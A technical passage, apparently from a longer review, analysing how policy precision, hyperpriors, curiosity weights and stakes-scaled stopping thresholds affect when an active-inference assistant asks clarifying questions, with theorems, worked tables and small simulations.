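Kandemir and Çelikok prove a general version of this trade-off. A softmax agent with fixed precision never permanently stops trying an action, because every action keeps a minimum probability. With two actions, one decision per episode, values capped at 1 and a precision of 4, that minimum is 0.9%. But however much the agent has learned, it keeps choosing the worse action at least that often, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

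If the aim is insurance against a wrong score, a scheduled check does better. In the example with ten questions, a designer could keep precision high and have the assistant put its most informative question once every ten days, whatever the scores. That would bring in nearly as many informative answers as γ = 1, with a ninth of the interruptions. (The schedule still relies on the agent's model to pick the question, so it can't help with a wish the model leaves out.)

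### A hyperprior that resists

When the agent infers its own precision, the gamma hyperprior determines how easily precision rises. Its mean is the shape divided by the rate. Raising both in proportion keeps the mean the same but makes the hyperprior stiffer, because evidence shifts the rate by a bounded amount, which matters less when the rate is larger. Schwartenbeck and Friston set both to 2 in their maze, for a mean of 1, while Schwartenbeck and colleagues used a shape of 4 and a rate of 1 as their common prior for snack choices.

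In the earlier calendar example, carrying the revised rate forward raised precision from 1 to about 6.8 in ten rounds. If shape and rate both start at 10 instead of 1, precision reaches only 1.2 in ten rounds, and the probability of asking falls from 0.38 to 0.35 rather than to 0.03. This stiffer hyperprior delays the rise but doesn't prevent it, since precision would still reach 6.8 after about 90 rounds. Resetting the rate after each trial, as Friston and colleagues do, is simpler and avoids this drift.

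The right starting precision depends on whether the agent can reverse its actions. At low precision, an agent that can reverse them asks questions by accident, while one that can't makes commitments by accident. In Schwartenbeck and Friston's maze, the two simulated groups with different rates also collected different average rewards.

### Sufficient curiosity

A more direct change is to multiply information gain by a weight. Li and colleagues give the fullest theory of how large this weight has to be. The threshold from the first section, which they call sufficient curiosity, is in symbols

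$$\beta_t\;\ge\;\min_x\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_t(y)]}{I_t(x)}$$

Here x ranges over the available queries, $I_t(x)$ is the information expected from query x, and $h_t(y)$ is the agent's estimate of outcome y's cost. A query's score is $\beta_t I_t(x)$ minus its expected cost, and the condition guarantees that at least one query scores zero or more.

Their consistency theorem concerns $w_t$, the total probability that the agent gives to wrong hypotheses. To bring its expected value down to ε, it suffices to run for

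$$T\;\ge\;\frac{\bar\beta_T\,H_0}{A\,\varepsilon}$$

steps, where $\bar\beta_T$ is the largest weight used so far, $H_0$ is the entropy of the prior, and A measures how well the queries separate the truth from its rivals. The proof is short:

1. Some query has a score of at least zero, so the chosen query does too. Its expected cost is therefore at most $\beta_t I_t$.
2. The agent's expected cost exceeds the cost it would expect if it knew the truth by at least $A\,w_t$. Costs are never negative, so $A\,w_t$ is also at most $\beta_t I_t$.
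3. On average, information gain is the drop in the entropy of the belief. Entropy can't fall below zero, so all the gains together can't exceed $H_0$.
4. Adding up the steps gives a total expected error of at most $\bar\beta_T H_0/A$, and dividing by T gives the average.

An agent has a limited amount to learn, and under this condition it keeps learning as long as it is wrong. The argument only bounds the average error over T steps, so it guarantees a small error at some step, but not necessarily at the last one.

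Li and colleagues also bound the total regret, the amount by which outcomes fall short of the best available. For a smooth unknown function that the agent models with a Gaussian process, they show that with high probability

$$R_T\;\le\;\bar\beta_T\,\rho_T+L\,k_T\sqrt{T\rho_T}+\sum_t B_t$$

where $\rho_T$ is the most information that T queries could give, L measures how sharply regret changes with the outcome, and $k_T$ collects constants and a slowly growing logarithmic factor. $B_t$ is the largest gap between the agent's cost estimate and the true regret. If that gap never shrinks, the last term grows at every step. For an assistant that treats silence as satisfaction, the gap would be the annoyance that people don't express.

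### The weight has to grow

A fixed penalty for asking makes the condition harder to meet. In version B, where the penalty is 0.1 and acting scores zero, the required weight is 0.1 divided by the information in the next answer.

| Agreeing answers so far | Belief | Information in the next answer | Required weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.193 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.126 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.045 | 2.2 |
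| 3 | 98.5% | 0.013 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 0.0032 | 31 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.0008 | 123 |

After the first few answers, each further agreement roughly quadruples the required weight. The largest weight also appears in the bound on the number of steps, so raising it to satisfy the condition means more steps are needed before the theorem's guarantee applies. In version A, where novelty is about one over twice the total count, the required weight rises in proportion to the number of answers. The bound on average error then levels off instead of falling to zero.

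This problem goes away if expected cost shrinks along with information. That can happen when the cost is regret and the agent is getting better at its task, but the cost of an interruption does not fall over time.

A fixed penalty also causes a problem for A. Li and colleagues define A through costs, so wrong hypotheses have to predict a higher expected cost than the truth does. If the penalty for interrupting is the same whatever the person wants, a question has an A of zero and the bound on the number of steps becomes infinite. The theorem doesn't cover such a question, though its answer may still be very informative.

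The theorem also assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses, and it is too optimistic when the agent considers the truth unlikely. If the assistant gives the true wish a prior of 0.001, $H_0$ is 0.008 nats, and the formula implies convergence in about 88 times fewer steps than from even odds, as if overconfidence sped up learning. The error is in step 3, which holds only on average, over answers that arrive as often as the agent predicts. For one particular wish with prior probability q, the same reasoning only bounds the total by $H_0/q$, which is 7.9 nats here and 1.4 at even odds.

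Kandemir and Çelikok reach a more pessimistic result for agents that learn transition probabilities. For any fixed weight on novelty, they construct a four-state problem in which a greedy agent has at least a 1/24 chance of taking the best action only a limited number of times and then never again. Unless the prior is extremely optimistic, the weight must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of episodes to keep regret to that order. They fix this by using the square root of novelty as the bonus instead. They also show that if the bonus fades more slowly than that, exploration itself causes more regret than necessary.

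Li and colleagues' advice seems to conflict. They suggest raising the weight when the expected information is small for learning, but starting with a large weight and lowering it as confidence grows for optimisation. A confident agent expects little information, so it would have to raise the weight under the first rule and lower it under the second. Which rule is right depends on whether cost or information has fallen faster, and an overconfident agent will misjudge that too.

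The curiosity weight can correct modest overconfidence. At a penalty of 0.02, the earlier assistant that assumed 95% reliability instead of the real 70% stopped at a lead of two answers. A weight of 3 makes it wait for a lead of three, which raises its real chance of being right from 84.5% to 92.7% and the average number of questions from 3.4 to 6.4. It would need a weight of about 52 to wait for a lead of four.

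### Experiments with the weight

Li and colleagues first tested the theorem in a small simulation with six hidden states and four actions. One action separated the states well, and the other three barely did. The results with curiosity weights of 2.0, 0.8 and 0.05 supported the claim that learning needs sufficient curiosity. They also varied the prior probability of the true state, but only from 0.25 to 0.7. Even 0.25 is higher than the one in six that a uniform prior would give, so no agent in this test had to overcome a prior biased against the true state.

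In a second simulation, the agent searched 200 points for the maximum of a wavy curve, with curiosity weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 6. Among the weights that were large enough, smaller ones worked better, because larger ones made the agent use queries to learn about poor regions.

A more realistic test simulated sensors that had to characterise a chemical plume without becoming saturated. The agent had to find the source among 400 possible locations, estimate the wind from 400 candidates, or work out which of six sources were active. It needed a larger curiosity weight in the tasks where measurements gave less information about the unknown, but too large a weight made the estimates worse. The researchers recommend starting with a moderate weight, raising it if information gain stays small, and stopping when the estimation error no longer improves. This works in a simulation because the error is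 known, but an assistant would have to ask the person to find it out.

The last test comes closest to learning what someone wants. The agent chose where to put energy equipment in a simulated power grid, with 40 inputs and four outcomes, such as cost and resilience. It learned how to trade off the outcomes from a simulated decision-maker who compared pairs of them. Regret levelled off only when the learned preferences settled and the curiosity weight was high enough. When the preferences had a constant bias, regret kept growing roughly linearly. The test used weights of 0.1, 1 and 10, and those above the sufficient level only added regret early on.

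All four tests are small. The reported averages come from five random seeds, and the error bars show only a fifth of a standard deviation, which makes the curves look more certain than they are. Each effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but the results don't establish a weight that a designer could reuse in another task.

### Three ways to set the threshold

Instead of weighting information, a designer can change what the agent compares with its threshold. Consider the lunch-order and contract assistants from the section on deference, whose stakes differ by a factor of a hundred. For both, going ahead is a mistake if the person wants the option less than half the time. Expected loss is the average harm from going ahead, with harm counted as zero when going ahead is not a mistake.

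| Counts for and against | Novelty | Chance of a mistake | Expected loss, lunch order | Expected loss, contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.084 | 6.3% | 0.013 | 1.3 |
| 13 and 5 | 0.027 | 2.5% | 0.002 | 0.22 |
| 26 and 24 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.038 | 3.8 |

With a novelty threshold of 0.02, both assistants keep asking in the top two rows and stop in the bottom one, where the person's wish is least clear. With a 5% limit on the chance of a mistake, they stop only in the middle row. If the person really wants the option 52% of the time, lowering the chance of a mistake in the bottom row to below 5% would take about 1,640 more answers. At 0.1 nats per answer, the lunch assistant would incur 164 nats in penalties to avoid an expected loss of 0.038.

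Comparing expected loss with the penalty avoids this. At a penalty of 0.1, the lunch assistant never asks and the contract assistant asks in every row. But expected loss is only an upper limit on what questions can save, because it assumes that the answers settle the matter. With counts of 13 and 5, the assistant would need at least nine answers against the contract to change its mind, and no plan of single questions reduces expected loss enough to offset its penalties. With counts of 4 and 1, asking once, then nine more times only if the first answer goes against the contract, reduces expected loss by 0.14 nats more than the penalties.

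For the contract at 13 and 5, the agent does better to let the person decide. If the person knows what they want, one decision removes the whole expected loss of 0.22 nats. The agent should therefore use expected loss to decide when to defer, but it needs a plan that looks several answers ahead to decide when to ask a question.

Averbeck computed such plans for the beads task, where only the ratio of reward to cost matters. Multiplying the reward by five therefore has the same effect as cutting the cost of a draw to a fifth, which in the earlier example moved the best time to guess from the second bead to the eleventh.

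Scaling with the stakes has a weakness, though, because expected loss is very sensitive to false certainty. Over the hundred silent days of the earlier example, novelty fell by a factor of about 20, but expected loss fell by a factor of more than a million. Stakes a hundred times larger can't offset that drop. It seems wise to also require a minimum number of direct answers, from different weeks, before an irreversible step. This minimum doesn't depend on the agent's belief, so overconfidence can't lower it. It will sometimes delay a decision that was already clear.

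### The price of asking too much

Burk and Averbeck (2023), in *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*, simulated both mistakes with the beads task. A correct guess earned 10, a wrong one lost 12, and each draw cost 0.10. All agents believed that 55% of the beads had the majority colour. A patient agent gave future rewards nearly full weight. An impulsive agent multiplied them by 0.55 at each step, so it drew fewer beads.

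The patient agent earned more when the real majority was 75%, but the impulsive agent earned more when it was 54%, because further beads cost money and hardly improved the guess. The patient agent's belief was only one percentage point off in the 54% urn. Relative to the variation between runs, though, the patient agent's advantage in the 75% urn was about five times the impulsive agent's advantage in the 54% urn.

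Errors in the assumed reliability of a person's answers have similarly unequal effects. *Embodied decisions as active inference* uses likelihood precision to set how fast evidence for an option builds up, much like the drift rate in psychologists' models of decision-making. With a penalty of 0.02 per question again, a scheduling assistant that assumes 70% reliability when the person is right 95% of the time asks 4.4 questions on average instead of 2.2. If it assumes 95% when the person is right 70% of the time, its chance of error rises from 3.3% to 15.5%. Underestimating reliability therefore does less harm than overestimating it, unless the assumed reliability falls below about 60%, where the assistant finds no question worth asking and asks none.

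### The settings side by side

The table covers the settings discussed so far. Where the evidence involves an agent learning someone's preferences, that someone was simulated.

| Setting | Direction that delays stopping | Side effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy precision | Lower if actions are reversible, higher if they are final | Low precision adds random questions and accidental commitments | Strong for the choice rule itself; no test on learning wishes |
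| Hyperprior on precision | Larger shape and rate with the same mean, or a reset after each trial | Slower to gain justified confidence | Weak: arithmetic from the update rule |
| Assumed reliability of answers | Lower, but not so low that questions seem worthless | More questions to reach the same confidence | Moderate: simulations of looking at noisy dots |
| Penalty for asking | Lower | More interruptions | Strong: follows from the stopping inequality |
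| Precision of preferences | Lower | Less concern for good outcomes | Moderate: maze simulations |
| Starting counts | Moderate, about 1 per outcome when there are two | A poor fit for people with fixed habits | Moderate: exact formulas, few direct tests |
| Hyperprior over the total count | A wide mixture of starting counts | Fails if no component fits the person | Good in entropy estimation, untested in these agents |
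| Count added per answer | Smaller, if novelty uses the usual formula | Slower learning | Good in statistics, untested for asking |
| Forgetting | Faster | Repeats questions when wishes are stable | Moderate: simulations with mixed results |
| Hidden state for change | A higher assumed chance of change | Discards knowledge that still holds | Weak to moderate: arithmetic and a related simulation |
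| Hypotheses and pruning | More hypotheses, later pruning | More computation, slower generalisation | Moderate for pruning, weak for missing wishes |
| Planning depth | Deeper | More computation | Moderate: maze simulations |
| Curiosity weight | Higher, and rising as information shrinks | Needless questions | Theorems under strict assumptions, small simulations |
| Stopping threshold | Scaled to the stakes, with a minimum number of direct answers | Delays some clear decisions | Good for scaling in decision theory; the minimum is untested |
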